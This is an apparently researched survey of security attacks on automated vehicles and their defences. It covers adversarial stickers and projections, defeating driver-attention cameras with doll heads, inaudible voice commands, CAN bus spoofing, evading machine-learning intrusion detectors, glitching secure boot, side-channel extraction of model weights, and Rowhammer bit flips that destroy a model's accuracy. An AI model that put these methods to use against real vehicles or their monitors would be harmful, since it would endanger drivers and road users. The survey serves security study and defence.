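The steering figures use the same units as the car's commands. False steering commands had the largest average effect because they bypassed the model, though the effect varied widely between trials. The projected markings changed the steering as much as FGSM did and required no access to the car.

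Network isolation would have stopped a remote attacker from using FGSM, PGD, the man-in-the-middle attack or denial of service in this form, because all four require the attacker to have already broken into the car's systems. It would not have stopped the projected markings, or an attacker who reached the internal wiring directly or had installed malicious software earlier.

PGD's effect on the frame rate depends on where the attacker runs it. In this test, the car's own computer calculated the false images, and processing time rose more than thirtyfold. A pattern printed beforehand would not cause that delay. The car also had only one camera and no map or other sensor that could reveal a false marking, so the steering figures are for an almost unprotected model. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any defences or measure whether the car left its lane.

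### Two readings of the weak results

This evidence may mean that laboratory success rates greatly overstate the danger. Stop-sign attacks with success rates of up to 71% caused no violations, 28 of 30 combinations failed on commercial cars, and simple rules prevented the steering attacks in CARLA. It may also mean that these attacks failed because their designers optimised them for a detector rather than a vehicle. Once Wang's group took braking distance into account, the violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Lidar spoofing developed similarly, from signals that produced no obstacle in 2019 to a collision with a dummy car in 2025.

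The chance that an attack succeeds depends on how much the attacker knows about the car. Someone who puts a printed copy of a published pattern beside a road, without knowing what software the passing cars use, will probably fail against most of them. The tests on commercial cars are the best evidence for this, although they involved only four cars. An attacker who knows the detector, the tracker and the braking distance has a much better chance, at least against a car that relies on one sensor. That conclusion rests mainly on simulation, and none of these studies demonstrated a redesigned sign attack on a commercial car.

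The average failure rate across vehicle models also matters less to an attacker who can choose his target. If one widely sold model misses an altered stop sign in every test, its owners are still exposed even if three other models detect the sign.

### Defences by the same standard

Defences, like attacks, may work on single images but fail on a whole vehicle, and for the same reasons. In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified the effect of existing defences on the whole driving system as a subject for future research. How much each type of defence is likely to help depends on whether the attacker wants to hide something or add something.

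Cross-sensor checks are probably most useful against attacks that hide obstacles. If the car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide it, but only one to create a false obstacle. If the car requires both to agree, the reverse is true. A designer therefore has to decide which error is worse, and missing a pedestrian in the road is fairly clearly worse than braking for a false obstacle. Such checks help less with signs, because lidar can detect a sign but generally not the speed limit printed on it. Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work on physical objects designed to deceive models that fuse camera and lidar data.

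Temporal consistency checks look for objects that appear, vanish or change in implausible ways. They should catch a brief flash or a detection that flickers between labels. A sticker is harder to catch because it stays on the sign, and a well-designed one produces the same wrong output from frame to frame. Remembering signs for a long time is also a form of temporal consistency, but it retains false signs along with real ones.

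Adversarial training shows the model altered inputs during training and teaches it the correct answers. In the notation used for adversarial inputs, the developer looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, an inner step finds the most harmful permitted change to each example, and an outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. This protects mainly against the kinds of change the developer included, so training against faint changes to every pixel may do little against a bold sticker.

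With a certified patch defence, a developer can prove mathematically that, for some images, no patch up to an assumed size would hide the object from the detector. One approach covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector on each version. If the patch is within the assumed size, at least one version covers it completely, and the detector can look for the object in what remains. The guarantee does not extend to a poster that replaces the whole sign, and running the detector many times per frame takes computing power that a moving car needs for other tasks.

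An imperfect defence against hiding can still be valuable, because a car that remembers signs may need to detect a sign only briefly, as Wang and colleagues point out. If the defence restores detection in 30% of attacked frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it fails six times in a row is $0.7^6$, or about 12%. The chance is higher if failures cluster. Against a fake sign, however, the defence has to succeed every time.

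### Interference on public roads

The attacks described so far were experiments, mostly in simulators or at closed sites. Wang's two studies, Wong and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues describe no confirmed case of someone maliciously using an adversarial input against a vehicle on a public road.

People have interfered with automated vehicles in simpler ways. In July 2023, activists from Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis in San Francisco to protest against the expansion of these services. The cars belonged to Waymo and to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. A car with a cone on its bonnet stopped and did not move until someone removed it.

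The cones exploited the cars' cautious driving and did not necessarily deceive a model, because there was an object on the bonnet and stopping was a reasonable response. This was in effect a manual denial-of-service attack, and it would have worked equally well on a car with no network connection. Unlike the stopping patches in CARLA, it required no knowledge of the car's software. The harm was mostly obstruction, though a stationary car can block an ambulance or a bus.

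An adversarial sticker could be much harder to recognise as an attack than a cone. When a car misses a stop sign, the record it leaves may look similar whether the cause was a sticker, glare or dirt. Investigators would need the camera images or the sign itself to tell the difference, and the attacker could remove the sticker before they arrived.

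## Access from inside: cabin sensors, diagnostic ports and wiring

A person inside a vehicle can reach inputs that a roadside attacker cannot, including the cabin camera, the microphones, the diagnostic port and the wiring behind the trim. Network isolation does not prevent this access. A robotaxi passenger may have a few unobserved minutes with the cabin sensors and any exposed socket, while a mechanic may have the car for a day, with tools that can command its control units. A thief may need only brief access to the right cable. In 2023, Ken Tindell of Canis Automotive Labs described how thieves reached the CAN bus of a Toyota RAV4 through its headlight wiring, then sent false messages that made the car behave as if a valid key were present.

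The owner has more time and privacy with the vehicle than anyone else with access to the cabin. Owners may want things the maker has ruled out, such as more engine power, a lower odometer reading, a paid feature for free, or driver assistance that works while they look at a phone, although security engineers usually think of them as the people to protect. They rarely want to crash, so the danger is a side effect. If the vehicle is isolated, the maker cannot send a software fix by radio when a new trick spreads, and has to wait for the next workshop visit.

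### Systems that watch the driver

Driver-assistance systems that steer still need a human ready to take over, so cars check whether the driver is paying attention. Older systems check for hands on the wheel, often by measuring the small twisting force that a resting hand applies. A weight applies a similar force, and drivers have used oranges, tennis balls and special magnets, according to the Czech article *Řidiči přechytračují kamery hlídající pozornost. Stačí plastová hlavička* from Auto.cz. In 2018 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered the seller of a purpose-made weight called Autopilot Buddy to stop selling it. In 2021 Consumer Reports testers used a weight to make a Tesla drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat.

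A cabin camera measures attention more directly. Tesla's tracks head position and eye movement (Electrek, 2026), and the car warns a driver who looks away for too long. In June 2026, Wired reported that some Tesla owners in China were putting miniature plastic heads of celebrities in front of the camera (summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *Tesla's driver-monitoring system are treating miniature plastic doll heads as real humans*). One Model 3 owner said a head had worked for about 250 miles of a 400-mile trip, for up to 30 minutes without interruption. Other owners used photographs, prints that seem to blink as the viewing angle changes, or small screens that played a looped video of a face. A seller of these screens claimed they never failed and that he had customers in the United States, Canada and Korea.

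These claims come from owners and sellers, and nobody has published a controlled success rate. The 250 miles out of 400 suggest that the trick also failed for part of the trip. However, similar reports come from several countries. In *Man Turns On Full Self-Driving In His Tesla*, Gatollari reports that an American owner told viewers a photograph of himself fooled his Model Y. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, gaming or watching television while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most capable driver-assistance software, controls the car.

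The doll heads are much simpler than an adversarial patch because nobody has to optimise them against a model. They resemble what the model was trained to recognise, a face looking ahead. A small head close to a camera also fills as much of the image as a real head farther away, so a single camera cannot easily judge its size. Critics quoted by Auto.cz complain that Tesla's system lacks the live-face check that ordinary smartphones have. Such a check might look for blinking or slight facial movements, which would catch a plastic head but perhaps not a looped video. A depth sensor would catch a flat screen. The software could also compare the face with other evidence, such as how the driver responds to a warning.

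The camera can fail without deliberate deception. *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) reports a case on a Canadian mountain pass in which the driver's sunglasses kept the system from detecting that he was asleep.

Tesla has responded with warnings, and a driver who ignores them can lose the assistance features for a week. Tesla's terms also state that circumventing the attention check may lead to permanent loss of the feature. Both penalties depend on the car or the company detecting the misuse, and a convincing fake face prevents the warnings that would lead to a suspension.

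Regulators have mostly focused on making driver monitoring more common. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partly automated driving systems as poor. Since July 2026, the European Union has required a distraction warning system in all new cars, which in practice makes cabin cameras and sensors standard equipment (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*). The system must warn a driver who looks down at the dashboard or console area for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, or for more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, according to the Russian news report *Новые требования ЕС привели к слежке за каждым водителем в машине* (Lenta.ru, 2026).

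The European rule is a general requirement to warn distracted drivers, not a response to the doll heads. It also requires the system to work as a closed loop, which suits a network-isolated vehicle, since the camera's model has to reach its decision on board. The rule will put many more of these models on the road, in cars whose owners may find the warnings annoying. Lenta.ru mentions reviewers' complaints that such systems mistake blinking or a turned head for drowsiness. Frequent false alarms would give more drivers a reason to defeat the camera.

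### Voice commands that people do not hear

Cabin microphones accept commands from anyone they can pick up, and some of those commands may be inaudible. The best-known demonstration is *DolphinAttack* (2017), by Zhang, Yan and colleagues at Zhejiang University. They put speech onto ultrasound, which people cannot hear, and relied on the microphone to convert it back. A perfect microphone would produce an output proportional to the sound pressure $v$. A real one adds a small distortion, so that its output is approximately

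$$av+bv^2 .$$

If the ultrasound carries a voice signal $m(t)$ in the form $v=(1+m)\cos\omega t$, then squaring it gives

$$bv^2=\tfrac{b}{2}(1+m)^2(1+\cos 2\omega t),$$

which contains the term $b\,m(t)$. This term is the original voice at its normal pitch. Filters remove the remaining ultrasound, and the speech recogniser receives an ordinary command. The recogniser makes no mistake, because the error occurs in the microphone.

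The attack worked on several phone and home assistants and on the voice-controlled navigation system of an Audi Q3. Its range was less than two metres, which is short for a roadside attacker but enough for a passenger or a device hidden in the cabin. Later, *CommanderSong* (2018) altered songs so that a speech recogniser transcribed a command while listeners mostly noticed only music, the audio equivalent of a faint adversarial change to an image. *Light Commands* (2020) varied a laser's brightness to make microphones register speech, even through a window.

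The harm an attacker can do depends on what the assistant controls. In many cars it can set a destination, make a call or change the temperature, but cannot steer or brake. A false destination is a nuisance to a human driver, but it changes the route of a self-driving car unless somebody has to confirm it. Isolation disables assistants that send recordings to a server, but an on-board recogniser remains vulnerable to all these methods. *DolphinAttack* proposes microphones that suppress ultrasound and software that looks for traces of the conversion. Asking for confirmation on a screen is a simpler protection, at least for commands that affect driving.

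### A message on the CAN bus

An attacker with access to the wiring can bypass the sensors and send measurements directly. This works because of how the CAN bus carries measurements. Suppose the brake control unit calculates a speed of 50 km/h from the wheels. It converts the speed to a whole number, puts the number into a message of up to 8 bytes, adds an identifier that marks the message as wheel speed, and transmits it. Every unit on the bus receives the message, but only the dashboard and the driving computer use it.

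The identifier states what the message is about, but neither the sender nor the recipient. If two units start to transmit at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness*, give the rule for turning the number in a message into a physical value:

$$V=o+s\,V_{\text{raw}},$$

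where $s$ is a scale and $o$ an offset that the maker has chosen. With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, a raw value of 5,000 means 50 km/h. Makers usually keep these rules secret, but researchers have worked out many of them by watching how the numbers change as a car drives.

A device connected to the bus therefore receives every message and can send messages with any identifier. The message format includes a check for transmission errors, and some makers add a counter, but the attacker's device can calculate both correctly because neither uses a secret.

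The genuine unit keeps transmitting, which makes imitation harder. If the brake unit reports 50 km/h and the attacker reports 20, receivers get both values in turn and may detect the conflict, as the Jeep's brake unit did when it switched off collision prevention. The extra messages also raise the message rate. In a masquerade attack, the attacker first silences the genuine unit, then sends false messages at its normal rate. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* that attackers can silence a unit by abusing the bus's error handling, which is meant to disconnect faulty units.

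### The diagnostic port

The easiest connection to the wiring is usually the diagnostic port near the driver's knees. Emissions rules in the United States and Europe require one so that inspectors and garages can read fault codes. In many older cars the port leads directly to a CAN bus. Through the port, a mechanic's tool can also test individual parts, recalibrate sensors and load software. False calibration data could shift everything a camera records, much as the light-bending film does, but without leaving anything on the lens.

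Owners sometimes end a vehicle's network isolation by plugging a connected device into the diagnostic port, even if the maker never fitted a modem. Insurers and fleet operators supply plug-in devices that record how a vehicle drives, and many have their own cellular modem. In 2015, researchers at the University of California San Diego took over such a device by text message and used it to apply and disable a Corvette's brakes, without using the car's own modem. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) lists the electronic logging devices that truck drivers use to record their hours among the known remote routes into a vehicle network.

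### False measurements in a driving model

A driving model uses internal measurements to interpret the outside world. It needs the car's speed to decide when to brake, and the speed and steering angle to work out how far the car has moved between two camera images. A car travelling at 15 metres per second that can slow down at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. If a false message reports 10 metres per second, the planner calculates a stopping distance of about 8 metres and may start braking 10 metres too late, even though the camera has detected the obstacle correctly. A planner that also estimates speed from camera images, lidar or satellite positioning could detect the mismatch.

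False data can also have a delayed effect. Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat a vehicle as a set of states, such as lane keeping, slowing down, parking and stopped, each of which uses different models and inputs. If the attacker can force a chosen action with probability $\alpha$, and the car would have taken that action anyway with probability $p$, the total probability is

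$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)p .$$

Suppose an attacker wants to stop a car that is in its lane-keeping state. In this invented example, the total probability of making the car slow down is 0.6 and of making it park is 0.4. The probability of then stopping it is 0.3 from the slowing state, which checks engine data, and 0.8 from the parking state, which uses satellite positioning. With one attempt at each step, the first route works 18% of the time and the second 32%, so the attacker should choose the parking route even though its first step is harder. This choice depends on engine and satellite data even if the lane-keeping models use neither, so a designer cannot judge an input only by the model that reads it directly. This is early theoretical work, and Choi and colleagues have not tested it on a vehicle.

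### Replacing the camera's images

Camera images usually travel to the driving computer over their own high-speed cable because a CAN bus is too slow. A camera with 8 million pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 images per second produces almost 3 gigabits per second, thousands of times what a CAN bus can carry.

An attacker who gets between the camera and the computer has much more control than one who puts a sticker on a sign, because they can set every pixel exactly, whatever the distance, angle or light. They can use faint changes that fail in physical tests, or replace the scene with a recording of an empty road. Defences against printed patches would not apply, because they assume that the change covers a limited area.

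A device on the cable affects only one car, and someone has to install it, whereas a sticker affects every passing car with a suitable model. The device must also keep up with the camera, which is hard if it calculates a new adversarial image for every frame, as the slowdown in the tests by Nguyen's group showed. A recording avoids the calculation but soon stops matching the car's movement unless the attacker adjusts the images. Lidar and radar would also still detect what is really ahead.

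### An attack on a single signal

If the car maker has added intrusion detection, an attacker needs false data that look normal. Ud din and Ahmed argue that a recording of ordinary network traffic is enough to produce them, without the confidential details of the car's design that earlier researchers had mostly assumed were necessary.

The target is a simulated lane-keeping system. A sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane, a filter combines this with the movement the system expects, and a controller steers to correct the difference. The attacker has access to the path between the sensor and the controller. He can read the other traffic but changes only the measured distance. He also needs a long recording of normal driving, made without anyone noticing, and must attack under similar driving conditions.

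From the recording, the attacker builds a simple statistical model that predicts the next reported distance from earlier reports, the steering and the car's rotation. He also measures how large the model's errors normally are. During the attack, he sends values that follow the prediction, with an added bias that grows slowly. Each value fits the one before it, so the filter gradually accepts the bias as part of the car's position. If the bias is $b$ and the controller steers until the reported position equals the intended position $r$, the true position $y$ satisfies approximately

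$$y+b=r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad y=r-b .$$

The car's controller moves it out of position while the reports show it following the intended path. The attacker never needs to know the car's dynamics, the settings of the filter or controller, or the type and threshold of the detector.

ud din and Ahmed compared this attack with one that used all of the confidential design data and with several cruder ones. They ran five machine-learning detectors and two conventional monitors, all set to raise false alarms on 1% of normal samples. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, lets an assessor add up points for the effort an attack requires, so a low score means high feasibility.

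| Attack on the reported distance | Largest deviation | Highest alarm rate of any monitor | Effort score | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow bias, learned from recorded traffic | 1.25 m | 2.4% | 8 | High |
| Slow bias, with confidential design data | 1.25 m | 2.2% | 21 | Low |
| Replay of old values | 23.2 m | 79.2% | 8 | High |
| Value held constant | 64.0 m | 66.2% | 1 | High |
| Random values | 24.9 m | 99.9% | 1 | High |
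| Value withheld | 1.0 m | 100% | 1 | High |

The learned attack kept the car beyond the researchers' limit of 0.9 metres from its intended path for 9.21 of the attack's 9.6 seconds. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide that deviated by 1.25 metres would have its side about 40 centimetres over the line. The two slow-bias attacks differ by 13 points, of which 7 come from knowledge of the design, 3 from expertise and 3 from time. Ud din and Ahmed conclude that an assessor who assumes the attacker needs design data will rate the feasibility as low when it should be high.

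They also object that the standard's calculation gives the maximum risk value of 5 to both the learned attack and the attack with random values, even though the detectors almost always notice the random values. They propose multiplying part of the risk by the share of samples that the best monitor misses, which gives the learned attack a score of 4.91 and the random values 1.01.

The result is convincing evidence against that assumption, but weaker evidence about real cars. The simulated vehicle weighed 380 kilograms and travelled at 20 km/h, and the averages come from three runs. The detectors were trained on only two simulated manoeuvres, and no second sensor measured the car's position in the lane. The system took 1,000 samples per second, so a 1% false-alarm rate means 10 false alarms every second. A usable detector would need either a much stricter alarm threshold, which might let the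 attack through even more easily, or a way to count alarms over time, which might reveal that the rate had more than doubled.

The high rating also rests on the assumption that the attacker can access the network. It includes only a moderate score for the attacker's window of opportunity, but on a strictly isolated vehicle someone would have to install the device by hand and record traffic with it. An assessor could reasonably give more points for that, unless the attacker owns the car.

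### Intrusion detectors as targets

The slow bias avoids detection because the data look normal. An attacker can also start with an obvious attack and adjust it against a surrogate of the detector until the surrogate no longer flags it. Longari and colleagues tested this on six machine-learning detectors, using more than two hours of traffic from an Alfa Romeo Giulia. Each detector either compresses and reconstructs messages or predicts the next one, and raises an alarm when the real message differs too much from its output.

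In one attack, false messages replaced 25 genuine ones and gradually moved a signal to a false value. The table gives the share of false messages that each detector caught. For the black-box attack, it gives the lowest share for any combination of surrogate and method. An attacker could not count on doing this well, because they would not know in advance which surrogate to choose.

| Detector | No evasion | White-box evasion | Black-box evasion |
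|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reconstruction | 43% | 7% | 27% |
| CANdito, a more complex reconstruction model | 78% | 65% | 68% |
| Short LSTM predictor | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| Long LSTM predictor | 63% | 12% | 45% |
| Short GRU predictor | 62% | 14% | 47% |
| Long GRU predictor | 62% | 17% | 48% |

LSTM and GRU are two kinds of neural network for sequences. An attacker who knew the detector could hide most of the false messages from five of the six detectors. Without that knowledge, in a black-box attack, the attacker did much worse but still lowered the detection rate by 10 to 17 percentage points. In another attack, which moved a signal to zero, black-box evasion lowered the rate by up to 43 points when the surrogate model had the same design as the target, and by at most about 22 points when the designs differed.

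Changes meant to evade detection sometimes made it more likely. In the attack that moved a signal to zero, changes produced using some surrogates raised other detectors' success by up to 17 points. In other cases, the altered messages avoided detection because they had become nearly identical to normal traffic, and they would no longer have had the intended effect on the car. A drop in detection therefore overstates the danger unless the messages still have that effect.

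The black-box condition also somewhat favored the attacker. Longari and colleagues trained the surrogates and the detectors on separate recordings from the same car, whereas a real attacker might have to record a different car of the same model. But the detectors were far from perfect even when no one was trying to evade them. During the gradual attack, about 71% of the messages the short LSTM predictor flagged were actually part of the attack, so a car could not safely block messages on that basis.

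Retraining a detector can help it recognise disguised data. Dang and colleagues inserted false values into recorded traffic from a Kia Soul. They altered 11 engine signals, because many of these signals rise and fall together and changing only one would have been conspicuous. Their white-box method then hid about 99% of the false data from the detector. After they retrained the detector on difficult examples, it was about 99% accurate on data disguised by four such methods. However, it had seen this kind of disguise before, and neighbouring ten-second samples shared nine seconds of traffic, so the test data may have closely resembled the training data. The slow bias of ud din and Ahmed is a different type of attack, and it is unclear from these results whether retraining would reveal it.

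### Authentication, locks and older vehicles

Message authentication removes the weakness that makes imitation possible. Two units share a secret key $k$, and the sender adds a short tag to each message:

$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{identifier},\,\text{data},\,\text{counter}).$$

The receiver calculates the tag itself and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The counter prevents an attacker from replaying an old message with its valid tag. A 24-bit tag has about 17 million possible values, so an attacker sending 100 guesses a second would need about two days on average to get one false message accepted.

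On an older CAN bus, however, a 3-byte tag and a 1-byte counter take up half of the 8 data bytes in each message. Sending the displaced data separately adds messages to a bus that may already be busy. Older control units may also lack secure storage for a key or the computing power to check every tag in time. According to ud din and Ahmed, CAN has no authentication because of the computation it requires and the limited bandwidth. They propose to study how an older vehicle could protect only the most important messages. Newer versions of the bus can carry 64 bytes or more per message, which leaves plenty of room for a tag and counter.

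A valid tag proves only that the sender had the key. If an attacker controls the unit that measures speed, its false readings carry correct tags. Authenticating reports at the sensor would stop the slow-bias attack, but the attack could still work if the attacker altered the measurement before the tag was added. Plausibility checks between sensors are therefore still useful.

Authenticated diagnostics apply the same idea to the port. Any tool can read emissions faults, but only an authorized tool can command a part, change a calibration or load software. Fiat Chrysler began putting a security gateway behind the port in its 2018 models. Independent garages then needed registered tools for work they had done without them. A stolen or shared registration could still open the port to an attacker, and the gateway does not stop an attacker who cuts into the wiring beyond it.

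Encrypting a camera's images stops an attacker from reading them, but the connection also needs authentication to stop him from replacing them. Each image also needs a counter or time stamp so that he cannot replay old ones. The camera and the computer must both support these protections, so an owner usually cannot add them to an older car with new software. They also do not stop an attacker from placing a doll's head or a transparent display in front of the lens, because the camera itself then records the false image.

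Locks and seals are easier to add. A fleet operator can lock the diagnostic port, put the driving computer in a sealed compartment and check the seals at the depot. The sealed compartment also makes it harder to remove the computer and copy its models. A car parked on the street can also be attacked through its exterior wiring, so makers can put headlights and similar parts on a separate bus behind a gateway. These measures can delay a passenger or a thief, but an owner has the keys to the locks and can replace the seals.

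## The driving computer: copying or altering the model

An owner with full physical access to the car can also remove the driving computer and study it on a workbench. Cars of the same type and software version generally carry the same models, so anyone who extracts a model from one car has a copy of the model in the others. An attacker doesn't need a complete car, because used-parts dealers sell computers from crashed ones. Network isolation cannot prevent this, since a vehicle that drives without a connection has to carry its whole model on board.

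People outside the manufacturers already know these computers well. In a lawsuit over a Tesla crash, the company said it could not find data about the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers turned to a hacker known as greentheonly, who had a following for recovering data from damaged Teslas. According to FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), which relays a Washington Post report, he found the data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. He was looking for crash records, not models, and worked from an existing copy.

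A software flaw can make access easier. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, describes one in Nvidia's Jetson series, small computers for robots, cameras and drones. An attacker with physical access could change the instructions the computer receives at startup, and might then run their own code or read and alter data. A maker can fix such a flaw with an update, but a weakness in the chip itself usually lasts as long as the computer.

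### Voltage faults on Tesla's Autopilot computer

Many driving computers use secure boot to keep out unauthorized software. A small program fixed in the chip checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. If someone has changed a program, its signature no longer matches and the computer does not run it.

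The check is a calculation that ends in a decision to continue or stop. A very short disturbance in the power supply can make the chip miscalculate or skip an instruction. If that happens during the decision, the chip may accept software it should have rejected. Engineers call this voltage glitching, a form of fault injection, and have known about it since the early 2000s.

In December 2023, researchers from the Technical University of Berlin described such an attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer at 37C3, a hacker conference. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that they worked on a unit from a recent car. The computer normally runs a heavily restricted version of Linux. The researchers wanted it to start a more permissive recovery version, which the signature check would otherwise have prevented. They needed several months to adjust their circuit and many more hours to find the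 right moment for the fault. Secure-IC's *How researchers attacked and broke TESLA Autopilot using Voltage glitch* puts the cost of the equipment at £520.

The attack gave the team full administrative access. *Back in the Driver's Seat* (CCC, 2023), the team's summary, states that they could extract code, user data and cryptographic keys. One key was unique to that computer, which used it to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The data included fragments of video from the car, but Keysight notes that unusual file formats slowed the analysis and that encryption blocked access to some of the contents.

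Neither account lists a driving model's weights among the recovered items. The attack is therefore strong evidence that an outsider can defeat the start-up protection of a production driving computer, but weaker evidence that an outsider can extract a complete, working model. The researchers worked on a computer outside a car, and neither account describes any change to how a car drives.

Keysight considers the method basic and thinks any professional hardware laboratory could repeat it. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells test equipment, but the modest cost of the Berlin team's equipment supports the claim. Keysight was surprised that the chip had no protection against faults.

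### Weights from electromagnetic measurements

An attacker may be able to recover the model's weights without breaking into the software. A working chip gives off a weak electromagnetic field that depends slightly on the numbers it is processing. Measuring a by-product like this to learn secret data is called a side-channel attack, and cryptographers have used such attacks against smartcard keys since the 1990s.

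Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, applied it to neural networks on two Jetson boards. Earlier side-channel attacks on graphics processors had recovered only a network's architecture. The new attack relies on the fact that a processor cannot add up all the inputs to an artificial neuron at once. It multiplies them by their weights and adds the results in steps:

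$$s_j=s_{j-1}+w_jx_j .$$

If the attacker knows the previous sum $s_{j-1}$ and the input $x_j$, he can calculate the sum that each plausible value of the weight $w_j$ would produce. The chip overwrites the old sum with the new one, and the field depends partly on how many bits change. For example, the old sum might be 3 (0011 in binary) and the weight 1, 2 or 3.

| Input | Bits that change if the weight is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 |
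|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A signal that falls steadily from the first input to the third points to a weight of 1. In a real processor, many other calculations run at the same time and almost mask this signal, so the attacker needs a huge number of measurements. The attacker finds the candidate weight whose predicted pattern correlates best with the measurements, then uses it to calculate the next sum. For 16-bit weights, Horvath and colleagues had to compare about 35,000 candidates.

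The researchers had to open each device, remove its heat sink, and place a small probe near the processor or its power circuit. They recorded the signal with a fast laboratory oscilloscope.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align them | 1–2 days | 1 day |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
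| Calculation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers recovered | First two | First only |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

The target network, EfficientNet-B0, has millions of parameters. At six minutes each, calculating 5 million weights one after another would take about 57 years, although an attacker can divide the work among many computers. In the deeper 8-bit layers, each step combines four weights, which raises the number of candidates to more than 4 billion. Horvath and colleagues conclude that they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a large company or a state could perhaps do it.

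The attacker also has to know the network's architecture and its inputs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, lists the ability to choose the inputs as a condition. Horvath and colleagues needed to choose inputs only to simplify the work on some 8-bit weights, and known random inputs were enough for the 16-bit weights. Someone with a driving computer on a workbench could probably supply known images through its camera connections.

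The researchers in this study practised on boards where they could run any network they liked, and did not attack a car's computer. Their networks classified everyday images and had random weights. A maker's own chip is not sold in that form, so an attacker might first have to break into one to practise on it. Once inside, reading the weights from memory would be much quicker than measuring them. The side channel matters most if a maker has protected the software so well that no easier route is left.

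### What a copied model makes possible

An attacker who has copied the model can make white-box attacks on the same neural network that the car uses, rather than on a surrogate, and can test them as often as he likes. If the copy processes 100 images per second, he can try 8.6 million simulated views in a day, whereas Wang's team drove each commercial car past each altered sign only three times. These trials leave no record in a car and send no requests to the maker's servers, so isolating the vehicles does not limit them.

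A copy of the surrounding software may be just as useful to an attacker as a copy of the model, because the code would reveal the tracker's rules and the braking distance that a well-designed stop-sign attack must account for. The attacker would still have to deal with printing, weather and any second sensor that contradicts the camera.

In the nearest example on a production car, researchers at Tencent Keen Security Lab used their access to the Autopilot computer to design the lane stickers and an image that turned on the wipers. Tesla replied, in a statement quoted by Electrek, that the researchers had displayed the image on a television directly in front of the windscreen, a situation drivers would not face. The objection is reasonable for the wipers, but it concerns how the image was delivered, not the value of access to the model.

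A new software version can make a copy of the model less useful, because a pattern designed for the old weights may fail on the new ones. Isolation could slightly help an attacker by allowing more time, since a vehicle updated only in a workshop keeps each version longer.

### One flipped bit

An attacker with administrative access might also replace the stored model with an altered one. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* describes a related voltage attack on Tesla's infotainment computer and reports that changes to that system survived restarts and updates. The attack did not alter a driving model, but it shows that a momentary fault can lead to a permanent change.

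Some attacks alter the weights only while the model is running. Many on-board models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number, from which the software calculates the real value with a scale factor. If the bits are $b_7$ to $b_0$, the number is

$$w=-128\,b_7+\sum_{i=0}^{6}2^i\,b_i .$$

A weight of 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. With an input of 10, the weight then subtracts 1,250 from the sum instead of adding 30. Flipping the rightmost bit would turn 3 into 2 and make hardly any difference.

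Rowhammer is a way for a program to flip bits in another program's data without opening that data or having permission to write to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge and refresh it many times a second. When a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row of memory, charge can leak from neighbouring rows, and a bit there may change before the next refresh.

Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, used this effect on 8-bit neural networks in the main memory of ordinary computers. 100 random bit flips lowered an image classifier's accuracy by less than 1%, but an attacker who knew the weights could calculate which bits mattered most and do far more damage. Across 12 network designs, between 2 and 24 chosen flips reduced the model to random guessing within minutes. The attacker had to flip only the chosen bits, since extra flips sometimes reduced the damage. Restarting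 the computer would generally remove the flips, because it loads a fresh copy of the model.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first Rowhammer bit flips in a graphics processor's own memory. They obtained eight flips on an Nvidia A6000 workstation card and attacked five image classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights. In this format, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A single flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%, about the same as guessing at random among its 1,000 categories.

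That was the worst result in up to 50 attempts, each with the flip in a different weight. On average, eight attempts were enough to destroy nearly all of a model's accuracy. Two of the four flips tested fell on less important bits and had almost no effect. Two other Nvidia cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no flips.

The A6000 attack worked only with error-correcting memory switched off. Such memory stores extra check bits with the data, so it can correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. Nvidia advised customers to switch it on, and TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists Jetson among the product lines the advice covered.

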